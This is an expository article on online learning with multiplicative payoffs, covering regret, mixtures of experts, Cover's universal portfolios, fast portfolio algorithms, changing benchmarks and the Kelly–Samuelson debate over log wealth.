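# Online learning when payoffs multiply and one bad round can ruin the total

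## Sums, products and what a regret bound promises

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory about making decisions in sequence, when a learner must act before knowing how good each action was and cannot assume that the future will resemble the past. Most of the theory adds up the learner's earnings from each round, so a bad round lowers the total by a limited amount and enough good rounds will make up for it. In some problems, the results multiply instead. An investor who reinvests everything multiplies a fortune by some factor each day, and the probability of surviving a series of dangers is the product of the chances of surviving each one. A single factor of zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the other factors are. How much of the additive theory carries over to products depends on a few easily overlooked assumptions, mostly about what happens near zero.

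### The learning protocol

An online learning problem runs for T rounds. In each round the learner sees an input, such as an X-ray or an email, picks an action and receives a payoff, a number that counts toward its total. Some problems have no inputs, and the learner picks from the same options every round. An adversary, who need not be a real opponent, chooses the inputs and the payoff of every action. This means that a guarantee has to hold for every sequence of inputs and payoffs, including one chosen to defeat the algorithm.

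With full feedback, the learner sees every option's payoff after it chooses. With bandit feedback, it sees only the payoff of the option it chose, like a gambler at a row of slot machines, which is why this literature calls the options "arms". In the foreword to the 2026 edition of Orabona's textbook *Online Learning*, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a program that must give each item one of ten labels. The environment may reveal the right label (full feedback) or only whether the guess was right (bandit feedback).

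An adversary can make every option bad, so the learner's total alone is a poor measure of performance. The theory compares it with a benchmark, usually the single option or fixed rule that would have done best over all T rounds in hindsight. Additive regret is the benchmark's total payoff minus the learner's. Many textbooks use losses instead of payoffs, in which case regret is the learner's total loss minus the benchmark's.

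Orabona opens with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the squared distance between the two. The best fixed guess in hindsight is the average of all the numbers. The learner cannot know that average in advance, but it can guess the average of the numbers so far. Orabona proves that its regret is then at most 4 + 4 log T on any sequence, where log is the natural logarithm. The proof works because the running average moves by an amount of order 1/t in round t, so guessing the previous round's average instead of the current one adds little loss. The bound is about 32 after 1,000 rounds and 59 after a million, or about 0.03 and 0.00006 per round.

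The usual goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, because the learner's average result then approaches that of the benchmark. Sublinear regret is sometimes impossible. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) presents an argument by Thomas Cover that uses only two rules, "always answer 0" and "always answer 1". The adversary waits for the learner's answer and declares the opposite correct. The learner errs in all T rounds, while the better of the two rules errs at most T/2 times, so regret is at least T/2.

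The learner can keep its expected regret low by choosing at random, provided the adversary sets each round's losses before the choice is drawn. The Weighted Majority algorithm keeps a weight for each of d experts (sources of advice), follows an expert with probability proportional to its weight, and after each round shrinks every weight by a factor that depends on that expert's loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1, its expected regret over T rounds is at most √(2T log d), which is about 68 for ten experts and 1,000 rounds.

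*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) lists bounded losses first among the restrictions the framework needs to make sense. If losses were unbounded, an adversary could keep shrinking their scale from round to round, and the learner would never recover from the first loss. Payoffs that multiply and can come close to zero create this problem.

### A thousand rounds, added and multiplied

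Suppose one learner receives a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds, and another receives 1 in 999 rounds and 0 in the remaining one. Both sums are 999. Against a benchmark that receives 1 every time, both learners have an additive regret of 1, or 0.001 per round, which is excellent by the standards of any additive theorem. But the product of the payoffs is about 0.37 for the first learner and 0 for the second. If each payoff is the chance of surviving that round, these products are the learners' chances of surviving all 1,000 rounds.

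The additive measure does not reflect the zero. It also understates the steady learner's loss, since a shortfall of a tenth of a percent per round has reduced that learner's product by almost two thirds.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with the loss of each round equal to minus the logarithm of its payoff. A payoff of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.999 gives about 0.001, 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.01 gives 4.6, and one in a million gives 13.8. A payoff of 0 gives an infinite loss. Maximizing the product is therefore the same as minimizing the sum of the losses, but the standard theorems require bounded losses, and these are unbounded.

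An additive problem with losses between 0 and 1 can also be turned into a multiplicative one by defining each payoff as exp(−loss). The payoffs then lie between about 0.37 and 1, and multiplying them is equivalent to adding the losses. Every theorem about additive losses in this range therefore also applies to products of payoffs that never fall below 0.37. With losses of up to 10, the lower limit would be exp(−10), about 0.00005. The difficulty comes from payoffs with no positive lower limit (a payoff floor), not from multiplication itself.

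Assuming a floor has a price, because the floor tends to turn up in the bound. When Orabona applies a standard algorithm to investment, he has to assume that each asset's daily price ratio stays between c and C, and the resulting regret bound is proportional to C/c. As c approaches zero the bound becomes worthless. (Other portfolio algorithms need no such floor.)

### What is left of the product

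Multiplicative regret, R, is the logarithm of the benchmark's product minus the logarithm of the learner's. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

learner's product = exp(−R) × benchmark's product.

Orabona and Hazan both define an investor's regret, R, as the logarithm of the benchmark's final wealth divided by the learner's. The learner therefore ends with exactly e^(−R) times the benchmark's wealth, which is 99% when R = 0.01, 37% when R = 1, and about one part in 22,000 when R = 10. If the learner's wealth falls to zero and the benchmark's does not, R is infinite.

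A statement about how fast R grows is therefore a statement about the fraction that remains:

| Growth of R | Example | Fraction left | After 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublinear | √T | exp(−√T) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| Logarithmic | log T | 1/T | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Constant | 1 | exp(−1) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Subconstant | 1/√T | exp(−1/√T) | 0.969 | 0.999 |

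Logarithmic and constant regret are sublinear too. The first row shows the √T regret typical of the experts problem. With ten experts the bound is 68, which, carried over to products, guarantees the learner only about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ of the best expert's product. The learner ends up with nearly all of the benchmark's product only in the last row, where total regret, and not just regret per round, goes to zero.

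Sublinear multiplicative regret can still be very good for an investor. Suppose the benchmark's wealth grows by 5% a round. After 1,000 rounds it has grown by a factor of about 1.5 × 10²¹, and a learner with a regret of √T has multiplied its own money about 29 million times. The learner's shortfall per round is a factor of exp(−R/T), which tends to 1, so the two growth rates per round converge. The same regret is disastrous when the payoff is a chance of survival. No probability exceeds 1, so the benchmark has no exponential growth to offset the loss, and the learner's own chance is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore require subconstant regret of a learner whose payoffs are chances of avoiding catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm.

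One could also define regret as the difference between the two products. Plaut and colleagues consider this but prefer the logarithms, with good reason. Suppose a benchmark survives each round with probability 0.99. After 1,000 rounds its product is about 0.00004, so no learner can fall short of it by more than that, even one that scored zero in the first round. The difference is tiny because the benchmark itself is very unlikely to survive all 1,000 rounds. That learner's logarithmic regret would be infinite. However, the logarithmic version breaks down when the benchmark's own product is zero, so Plaut and colleagues assume a floor for the benchmark's payoffs, though not for the learner's.

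### The mean, the logarithm and the typical run

When the factors are random, "a large product" can mean several things. For example, suppose a player must stake everything each round on a fair coin flip that multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average factor is 1.05, so expected wealth after 100 independent rounds is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the starting wealth. But a typical run has about 50 heads and 50 tails, and each head-tail pair multiplies wealth by 0.9, so median final wealth is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the starting wealth. The player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, which happens in about 14% of runs.

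Both figures are correct. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that in this same bet, almost everyone ends with negligible wealth while a few fortunes grow exponentially and dominate the average. In *Ergodicity economics*, Collins simulated 10,000 players who each began with $100. After 100 flips, the median player had $0.52, and 86% had less than they started with. The mean was $16,697, above the theoretical $13,150. One player, who flipped 71 heads, had $117 million, or 70% of all the money. Without that player, the mean would have been about $5,000. When Collins extended the simulation to 1,000 flips, the mean fell to $24, although the theoretical mean was astronomically large. The sequences of flips that produce the theoretical mean had become so rare that none of the 10,000 players got one.

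The expected logarithm is ½ log 1.5 + ½ log 0.6, or about −0.053, which corresponds to a loss of about 5% per round and is consistent with the median. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) gives the general rule that when a gamble's payoffs multiply over repeated rounds, the growth rate of a single fortune converges to the expected logarithm with probability one. A player would accept this bet to maximize the expected product but refuse it to maximize the expected logarithm.

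The logarithm is sometimes the wrong guide. Suppose the product is a chance of survival, and the learner flips a fair coin once, at the start. On heads it receives a payoff of 1 in every round, and on tails it receives 0 in the first. The expected product is ½, which is the learner's chance of survival, but the expected logarithm is minus infinity, the same as for certain death. The logarithm is therefore the stricter standard. Since the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, a bound of R on expected multiplicative regret guarantees that the learner's expected product is at least exp(−R) times that of a fixed benchmark. The coin example shows that a guarantee on the expected product does not, in turn, bound the expected multiplicative regret.

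### Wealth, welfare and survival

In the literature, the product can represent wealth, as in the bet, or the probability of survival, where each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round given that none has happened before. Plaut and colleagues point out that the rounds need not be independent, because by the chain rule the product of these conditional probabilities equals the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

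The product can also measure welfare, if each round serves a different person and nobody should receive next to nothing for the sake of the rest. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) evaluates a bandit algorithm by the geometric mean of its expected rewards, which is the T-th root of their product over T rounds. Nash regret is the difference between the best arm's mean reward and this geometric mean. Taking the root makes this a much milder standard than survival. A learner that keeps a fraction exp(−√T) of the benchmark's product keeps exp(−1/√T) of its geometric mean, or 97% after 1,000 rounds.

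The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. Barman and colleagues average over the algorithm's randomness in each round first and multiply afterwards. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) proposes computing the geometric mean along each complete run and then averaging over runs. Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 1 and 0, and a learner picks between them by a coin flip in each of T rounds. Its expected reward is ½ in every round, so the geometric mean of its expected rewards is also ½. But nearly every run includes at least one pull of the worthless arm, which makes the product zero, and the geometric mean averaged over runs is only 2⁻ᵀ. A bound on the geometric mean of expected rewards can therefore hold even if almost every run ends in ruin. That may be acceptable when the rounds are different people who each get a fair chance, but it is plainly unacceptable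 when they are one person's successive risks.

### How rich a set of rules a learner can handle

When inputs vary from round to round, the benchmark is a rule that maps inputs to actions, and how well the learner can do depends on how many rules it must consider. For example, inputs might lie between 0 and 1, with the correct answer being "yes" below an unknown cutoff a and "no" otherwise. Each possible cutoff defines one rule, and together these threshold rules form a class, called a policy class when the rules prescribe actions. This is about the simplest infinite class, yet an adversary can make the learner keep making mistakes forever.

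The adversary begins with the input 1/2. If the learner answers "yes", the adversary says "no", so the cutoff is at or below 1/2, and the next input is 1/4. If the learner answers "no", the adversary says "yes" and goes on to 3/4. Each of the adversary's answers halves the interval where the cutoff can lie but never empties it, so some threshold always agrees with all the adversary's answers so far, even though the learner is wrong every time.

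The Littlestone dimension measures how long an adversary can keep forcing mistakes. The adversary's plan can be drawn as a binary tree, with an input at every fork and one branch for each answer. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. For thresholds, such trees can be arbitrarily deep, so the dimension is infinite. For a finite class, it is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. Malliaris and Moran (2021), in *Model theory and agnostic online learning via excellent sets*, summarize two consequences. If some rule in the class is always right, the best deterministic learner makes exactly as many mistakes in the worst case as the Littlestone dimension. If no rule is always right, the best possible regret is of order √(dimension × T).

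The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. For thresholds it is 1, because a single input can get either answer, but no threshold answers "no" to the smaller of two inputs and "yes" to the larger. The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, and a finite value is enough for learning when inputs come at random from a fixed distribution. For example, if the inputs to a threshold are drawn uniformly from the interval, the learner can err only when a new input lands between the largest known "yes" and the smallest known "no". After t rounds that gap has an expected width of at most 2/(t + 1), so the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 rounds is at most about 15.

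Smooth inputs lie between fully random inputs, which are a generous assumption, and fully adversarial ones, which are a harsh one. In each round, the adversary chooses a distribution and the input is drawn at random from it. A distribution is σ-smooth if no region has more than 1/σ times the probability it would have under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.01, the adversary can concentrate all its inputs in one hundredth of the interval, but no less. The halving trick then no longer works, because after 14 halvings the remaining gap is 1/16,384 wide and the adversary can hit it with a probability of at most about 0.6%.

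Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that a finite VC dimension d suffices for learning against an adversary whose inputs are σ-smooth, even one that adapts to everything the learner has done. Expected regret is of order √(T d log(1/σ)), apart from smaller terms and logarithmic factors, and they give a nearly matching lower bound. Their proof replaces each smooth input with a batch of somewhat more than 1/σ evenly spread random ones, which very probably contains the original input. Any failure caused by the adversary's inputs bunching together is then at least as likely with the larger random set, and older theory already covers random sets. Since the bound depends on σ only through its logarithm, regret grows slowly as the inputs become less random. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, had already found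 that exponentially small noise makes half-spaces, the counterpart of thresholds in higher dimensions, learnable.

All these results bound the number of mistakes, but not the loss from each one. With a class of Littlestone dimension 3, a learner can limit itself to three mistakes over any number of rounds, provided some rule in the class is always right. If each mistake brings a payoff of 0.9 and every other round a payoff of 1, the learner keeps at least 73% of the product. If a mistake brings a payoff of 0, the first one wipes out the total. Choosing answers better can't prevent this, because Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that an adversary can force three mistakes on any deterministic algorithm that must answer every round. An investor can avoid this by splitting money across several answers, which isn't possible when each answer must be a yes or a no.

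## Dividing the stake: mixtures of experts and universal portfolios

An investor who does not know which of ten funds will collapse can put a tenth of the money into each. Whatever happens to the other nine, the investor still has a tenth of what the best fund earns. This plan is an online learning algorithm whose multiplicative regret never exceeds log 10, no matter how many rounds there are or how low the payoffs fall. It needs full feedback and a stake the learner can divide.

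### The mixture identity

Suppose there are N experts, and let P(t, i) be the product of expert i's payoffs over the first t rounds, with P(0, i) = 1. In round t the learner gives each expert a share of its stake proportional to P(t − 1, i), which is what one unit of money left with that expert from the start would now be worth. The learner's payoff is the average of the experts' payoffs, weighted by these shares. Since P(t − 1, i) times the expert's new payoff is P(t, i),

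learner's payoff in round t = [P(t, 1) + … + P(t, N)] / [P(t − 1, 1) + … + P(t − 1, N)].

Multiplying these fractions over all T rounds cancels every sum except the last numerator and the first denominator, which is N:

learner's product = [P(T, 1) + … + P(T, N)] / N.

So the learner's product is the average of the experts' products. An average of N nonnegative numbers is at least 1/N times the largest, so the learner keeps at least 1/N of the best expert's product, and its regret is at most log N. The derivation doesn't require a payoff floor. The weights become undefined only if every expert that still has money pays 0 in the same round, and then the best expert's product is 0 too.

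The learner can also start with unequal shares. If an expert starts with share q, regret against that expert is at most log(1/q), which Orabona derives as a special case of a more general weighted-average algorithm. An investor who gives half the money to one trusted expert is sure of at least half that expert's product, but has a weaker guarantee against the others.

The Weighted Majority algorithm uses similar weights but follows a single expert drawn at random. A learner who can divide the stake among the experts receives the weighted average of their payoffs. For ten experts, 1,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, dividing the stake raises the guaranteed fraction of the best expert's product of payoffs from 3 × 10⁻³⁰ to 1/10.

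When an expert pays 0, the learner loses only the part of its stake held by that expert. Suppose the learner divides its stake equally among ten experts, a different expert pays 0 in each of the first nine rounds, and every other payoff is 1. The learner's payoffs are then 9/10 in the first round, 8/9 in the second, and so on down to 1/2 in the ninth, and their product is 1/10.

### Why log N is the best possible

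No algorithm can guarantee regret below log N. Suppose an adversary picks one expert at random to pay 1 in the first round while the rest pay 0, and every expert pays 1 from then on. The best expert's product is 1, and the learner's is the share of its stake that it gave the chosen expert, so its regret is −log(share). The expected regret is the average of −log(share) over the N experts. Because the shares add up to 1, this average is smallest when every share is 1/N, where it equals log N. The regret is therefore at least log N for at least one choice of expert.

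With N = 10, equal shares always leave the learner with 0.1, a regret of 2.3. A learner that puts 91% on a favorite and 1% on each of the others ends with 0.91 one time in ten and 0.01 otherwise. Its expected product is also 0.1, but its expected regret is 4.2. If it stakes everything on one expert, it ends with either 1 or 0. The expected product is still 0.1, but the expected regret is infinite. This is why it matters so much when a learner must choose a single action and cannot divide its stake.

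Hedging therefore still works when payoffs can be zero, but it can reduce the total by a constant factor. An investor whose benchmark grows by 5% a round makes up a tenfold loss in about 47 rounds, but a tenfold reduction in the chance of survival is permanent. A learner cannot achieve subconstant regret here without another source of information, such as a mentor.

### Rebalanced portfolios

An expert can also be a rule for splitting money among several assets. Hazan describes a market with two volatile stocks. Each day one doubles and the other halves, and the next day they switch. Money left in either stock returns to its starting value every two days, and so does money split between them once and then left alone. But an investor who restores an even split every morning multiplies wealth by ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25 each day, and after 20 days has about 87 times the starting amount.

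A constantly rebalanced portfolio is a fixed set of proportions that the investor restores every round. The best one in hindsight does at least as well as the best single asset, since holding one asset is a special case. It is also a sensible target when the market is random rather than adversarial. Jézéquel, Ostrovskii and Gaillard (2022) point out in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* that such portfolios are optimal if each round's returns are drawn independently from the same distribution.

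There are infinitely many of these portfolios, so log N is no use as a bound. Cover (1991), in *Universal Portfolios*, nevertheless averaged over all of them and showed that, under mild conditions, the result has the same exponential growth rate as the best one. His algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a starting distribution, or prior, over all portfolios, such as the uniform one.
2. In each round, work out how much money each fixed portfolio would have made so far.
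3. Hold the average of all the portfolios, weighting each by its prior weight times that amount.
4. Observe the payoffs of all the assets and repeat.

The mixture identity still holds with an integral in place of the sum, so the learner's wealth always equals the prior-weighted average wealth of all rebalanced portfolios.

In Hazan's market, a learner with a uniform prior starts with an even split and multiplies its wealth by 1.25 on the first day. Suppose the first stock doubled that day. Portfolios holding more of it did better and gain weight, so the learner moves to 60% in the first stock. That stock then halves, and the learner multiplies its wealth by 1.1, while the even split again gets 1.25. Such mistakes shrink as the record gets longer. After 1,000 days the learner has about 6.6% of the best portfolio's wealth, having grown by an average of 24.7% a day compared with the best portfolio's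 25%.

A learner that divides its money among infinitely many portfolios can still end with a substantial fraction of the best one's wealth, because portfolios close to the best do almost as well. Blum and Kalai used this fact in *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs* to give a simple analysis that also extends to markets with a fixed percentage commission. Without commissions, the argument starts with all portfolios that put a fraction T/(T + 1) of the money into the best portfolio and the remaining 1/(T + 1) into any mixture. Payoffs are never negative, so each of these portfolios earns at least T/(T + 1) times what the best portfolio earns in every round. After T rounds, each ends with at least (T/(T + 1))ᵀ of the best portfolio's wealth, which is more than 1/e, or about 37%. With d assets, a portfolio has d − 1 free proportions, so these nearby portfolios form a copy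 of the whole set shrunk by a factor of T + 1 in d − 1 directions. They make up a share 1/(T + 1)^(d−1) of the uniform prior. The learner's regret is therefore at most 1 + (d − 1) log(T + 1), again without any floor.

### The constants, and the role of the prior

A better prior halves the leading term of this bound. Orabona proves that, for any prior, the learner's worst case is a market where exactly one asset pays 1 in each round and the rest pay 0, like a series of horse races. It is then enough to compare priors on such markets. Besides the uniform prior he analyzes one called Dirichlet(½), which puts more weight on portfolios with almost nothing in some of the assets. Applied to two assets over 10,000 rounds, the formulas give these fractions of the best rebalanced portfolio's wealth:

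| Market | Uniform prior | Dirichlet(½) prior |
|---|---|---|
| The same asset pays 1 in every round | 1/10,001 | 1/177 |
| Each asset pays 1 in half of the rounds | 1/80 | 1/125 |

In the market of the first row, a learner with the uniform prior puts 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on of its wealth in the winning asset, and the product of these fractions after T rounds is 1/(T + 1). With the Dirichlet(½) prior, the fractions are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on, and their product is about 1/√(πT). The second learner moves its wealth into the winning asset faster but never sells the losing asset completely, so it would not be ruined if the winner one day paid nothing. Its prior does a little worse in the balanced market but far better in the one-sided market, so it has the better worst-case guarantee.

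For d assets, the regret with the Dirichlet(½) prior is at most (d − 1)/2 × log T plus a constant that depends on d. *Universal Portfolios with Side Information* (Cover and Ordentlich, 1996) gives a simple form of the bound, which for two assets is ½ log(T + 1) + log 2. The guaranteed fraction is then 1/(2√(T + 1)), or about 1/200 after 10,000 rounds. The 1/177 figure comes from Orabona's slightly sharper version of the bound.

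No algorithm can guarantee much more. Jézéquel and colleagues cite a lower bound on the worst-case regret of any algorithm, with the same leading term of (d − 1)/2 × log T. For two assets, the bound is close to ½ log(πT/2) when T is large, so no algorithm can guarantee more than about 1/125 after 10,000 rounds. That is about √2 times 1/177, and the ratio does not grow with time.

The number of assets matters much more. For three assets, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) derives a guaranteed fraction of 1/(2T + 1) from Cover and Ordentlich's theorem, which is 1/20,001 after 10,000 rounds. For ten assets, the theorem gives about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ after the same number of rounds. A learner that competed only with the ten single assets would be sure of 1/10 of the best, so competing with their mixtures gives a much weaker guarantee in the worst case. Even so, 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ over 10,000 rounds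 is a loss of only about 0.4% a round, which the higher growth of a good mixture can easily outweigh. An investor can also give half the money to each method and, by the mixture identity, end with at least half of what either would have earned alone.

The guarantee weakens further when the benchmark can respond to side information. Cover and Ordentlich let the benchmark use a different portfolio for each of k possible states of the world, and the learner observes the current state before it invests. For two assets, their bound on the learner's shortfall in log wealth becomes k times as large. With ten states and 10,000 rounds, the guaranteed fraction of the benchmark's wealth falls from 1/200 to about 10⁻²³.

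### Why faster algorithms have trouble near zero

Cover's algorithm has nearly the best possible regret, but computing the average over all portfolios is very slow. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Universal Portfolios* (Kalai and Vempala, 2002), every earlier implementation took time exponential in the number of stocks. The paper's method instead samples portfolios at random, in time proportional to about d⁴T¹⁴ per round when T is larger than d. This is polynomial but still impractical, since ten assets and 1,000 rounds would require about 10⁴⁶ steps per round. Better sampling methods have since reduced the exponent, but the running time still grows too fast with T.

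Most fast algorithms instead reduce each round to a gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss would change with each holding. Online gradient descent moves the portfolio a small step in the direction that would have lowered the last loss, then takes the nearest valid portfolio. Exponentiated gradient multiplies each holding by a factor that depends on its entry in the gradient, then rescales the holdings to add up to 1.

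With the logarithmic loss, the gradient's entry for an asset is minus the asset's payoff divided by the whole portfolio's payoff. If a learner has 1% in an asset that pays 1 and 99% in one that pays 0, the portfolio's payoff is 0.01 and the first asset's entry is −100. With only 0.01% in that asset, the entry is −10,000. A step size that suits ordinary rounds would be far too large for such a round, and one small enough to be safe would make the learner adapt very slowly the rest of the time. The regret bounds for these algorithms therefore contain a factor G, the size of the largest gradient.

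To keep G finite, a theorem can either assume that no asset ever does much worse than the best asset in the same round, or require the learner to hold a minimum amount of every asset. The assumption amounts to a payoff floor. If payoffs always lie between 0.01 and 1, exponentiated gradient with two assets has a regret bound of about 11,800 after 10,000 rounds, while the universal portfolio has a bound of 5.2 without needing a floor. Requiring a minimum holding can also weaken the regret guarantee. Luo, Wei and Zheng (2018) note in *Efficient Online Portfolio with Logarithmic Regret* that mixing a little of the uniform portfolio into a gradient method called online Newton step gives, at best, regret of order d√(T log T) instead of regret that grows with log T.

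Online Newton step uses the curvature of the loss. Here exp(−loss) is the portfolio's payoff, which is linear in the holdings. A loss is called exp-concave when exp(−loss) is concave, as it is here, and such losses curve upward strongly in the direction of the gradient. The algorithm keeps a running matrix of past gradients and takes smaller steps in directions where that matrix is large. Hazan proves a regret bound of order d log T times a term that grows with G.

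Luo and colleagues removed G. A gradient is very large only when the learner holds very little of an asset that suddenly does well. It holds little because the asset did badly before, so the learner has already earned more than that asset and can give up some of its lead. Their algorithm, Ada-BARRONS, adds a penalty to online Newton step that rises steeply as any holding approaches zero, and it raises the learning rate for assets with small holdings so that the learner can buy them back quickly. In the analysis, this produces a negative term that cancels the large gradients. The right setting for one parameter depends on the learner's own future choices, so the algorithm starts with a guess and, whenever a test fails, halves it and restarts.

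The next table follows the comparison by Jézéquel and colleagues. It leaves out constant factors in the regret and logarithmic factors in the running time.

| Algorithm | Regret | Time per round | Needs bounded gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal portfolio | d log T | d⁴T¹⁴ | No |
| Online gradient descent | G√T | d | Yes |
| Exponentiated gradient | G√(T log d) | d | Yes |
| Online Newton step | G d log T | d², plus a projection | Yes |
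| Soft-Bayes | √(dT log d) | d | No |
| Ada-BARRONS | d² log⁴ T | d^2.5 T | No |
| BISONS | d² log² T | polynomial in d | No |
| AdaMix+DONS | d² log⁵ T | d³ | No |
| VB-FTRL | d log T | d²T | No |

The powers of the logarithm matter more than they seem to. For ten assets and 10,000 rounds, the expression in the table is about 92 for VB-FTRL, 480 for Soft-Bayes, 8,500 for BISONS and 720,000 for Ada-BARRONS. These figures are only a rough guide because the expressions omit constants, but the one for Ada-BARRONS stays larger than the one for Soft-Bayes until about 10¹⁵ rounds. Ada-BARRONS matters mainly because it showed that a reasonably fast algorithm can have logarithmic regret without a floor.

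VB-FTRL, by Jézéquel and colleagues, was the first practical algorithm to match the universal portfolio's regret up to a constant factor. In each round it picks the portfolio that minimizes the sum of past losses plus two penalties, one that keeps holdings away from zero and one based on the curvature of the past losses. The curvature penalty is essential because, with only the first penalty, regret in some markets grows like 2ᵈ log T log log T, where d is the number of assets and T the number of rounds. This result disproved an earlier conjecture that the first penalty would be enough. Jézéquel and colleagues derive the method by replacing Cover's distribution over portfolios with a bell curve cut off at the edges, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute an integral. They say it can run on a personal computer with thousands of assets and rounds.

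Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) still list VB-FTRL and AdaMix+DONS as the two best compromises between regret and speed. VB-FTRL has lower regret but slows down as past rounds accumulate, while the time AdaMix+DONS needs per round hardly depends on the number of rounds, T. The open question is computational, because Cover's algorithm already achieves logarithmic regret for a learner with a divisible stake, even when payoffs are near zero.

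### Benchmarks that change over time

A fixed portfolio is a weak benchmark if the market changes halfway through, but no learner can compete with a benchmark that may change freely. In each round, an adversary can make the asset with the learner's smallest holding pay 1 and the others 0. With d assets, the learner then keeps at most a fraction 1/d of its wealth per round, while a strategy that always held the paying asset would lose nothing, so regret over T rounds is at least T log d.

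Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how much the benchmark moves. Its path length, P, is the sum of the absolute changes in its holdings from one round to the next, so switching everything from one asset to another adds 2. They prove that when √(dTP) exceeds d log T, the worst-case regret is at least of order √(dTP), capped at order T. They also prove that some algorithms match this bound up to logarithmic factors.

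One of these algorithms slightly modifies Cover's. After the update in round t, it moves a fraction 1/t of the weight back to the uniform prior. Without this step, a portfolio that did badly for 5,000 rounds could have so little weight that it would need thousands of good rounds to recover. If the benchmark switches portfolios S times, the modified algorithm's regret is of order d(S + 1) log(dT), roughly the total regret of running a new universal portfolio on each stretch between switches.

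*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* uses a mixture over starting times to detect changes in a stream of data. For each round s, the mixture sets aside a share of the initial stake for a universal portfolio that starts in that round. If the share for round s is q, the total wealth n rounds later is at least q/(2n + 1) times what the best rebalanced portfolio of three assets earned over those n rounds. This again follows from the mixture identity, because a sum of nonnegative amounts is at least as large as any one of them.

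A payoff floor lowers the rate at which regret must grow against changing benchmarks, but not against fixed ones. If the gradients are bounded, Zhang and colleagues obtain a regret that grows like T^(1/3) P^(2/3) instead of √(TP). With T = 10,000 and P = 1, these are about 22 and 100, before constants and logarithmic factors. Their lower bound uses a benchmark that keeps nearly all its money in one asset and tiny amounts in a few others, which it replaces from one block of rounds to the next. These changes hardly move the benchmark, but the learner has to find the new assets each time, because it loses everything if the only asset that pays is one it doesn't hold.

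Path length is the same for a move from 0% to 1% of an asset as for a move from 50% to 51%, although the first may decide whether the learner survives. Zhang and colleagues also use a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which gives more weight to a change when the proportions are small. It is about 0.059 for the first move and 0.007 for the second. With this measure they recover the faster rate without any bound on the gradients, so benchmarks that stay away from the edges are easier to follow even if payoffs can be zero.

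### Kelly, Samuelson and the logarithm

All these guarantees concern the logarithm of wealth, and people have long disputed whether an investor should care about it. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, made the case for it in 1956. He considered a gambler who knows the odds, bets repeatedly and reinvests the winnings. By the law of large numbers, the growth rate of the gambler's wealth settles at the expected logarithm, as in the previous section. With a probability that approaches 1, a gambler who maximizes this will end up ahead of one whose strategy has a lower expected logarithm. Kelly stressed that he used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, and that his argument did not depend on how much the gambler values money.

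The coin from the previous section multiplies a stake by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. If the player can choose what fraction of wealth to stake, the expected logarithm of wealth is highest at 25%. Heads then multiplies total wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, and median wealth after 1,000 flips is about 500 times the starting amount, whereas staking everything leads to almost certain ruin.

In a 1971 paper, the economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but called it a fallacy to conclude that everyone should prefer a strategy because it almost certainly ends up ahead. In standard economic theory, a person maximizes expected utility, which depends on how bad the rare bad outcomes are as well as how often they happen. Maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth is right for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, but it is generally wrong for anyone else, however long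 the game lasts.

For example, suppose a more cautious player's utility is −1/wealth. The best fraction for this player to stake on the coin is about 12.5%, half of Kelly's. Because the flips are independent and utility depends on a product, the expected utility splits into one factor per flip, so the best fraction is the same for ten flips as for a million. After 1,000 flips, this player's median wealth is about 105 times the starting amount, compared with 500 times for the Kelly player, but the chance of finishing with less than the starting amount is about 0.4% instead of 4%. As the number of flips grows, the Kelly player becomes more certain to finish ahead of the cautious player, but switching to Kelly's fraction would still lower the cautious player's expected utility.

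The two sides agree on the theorems but disagree about the criterion. Kelly's criterion ignores outcomes whose probability goes to zero, while Samuelson's counts them, and their size can grow as fast as their probability shrinks. Samuelson has the stronger argument as a matter of personal choice, since the law of large numbers does not determine how much a person should fear a 4% chance of loss. His objection does not affect Cover's regret bound, which compares two amounts of money on every sequence of payoffs and assumes no probabilities or utilities. But the objection does affect whether the portfolio with the highest final wealth in hindsight is worth aiming for.

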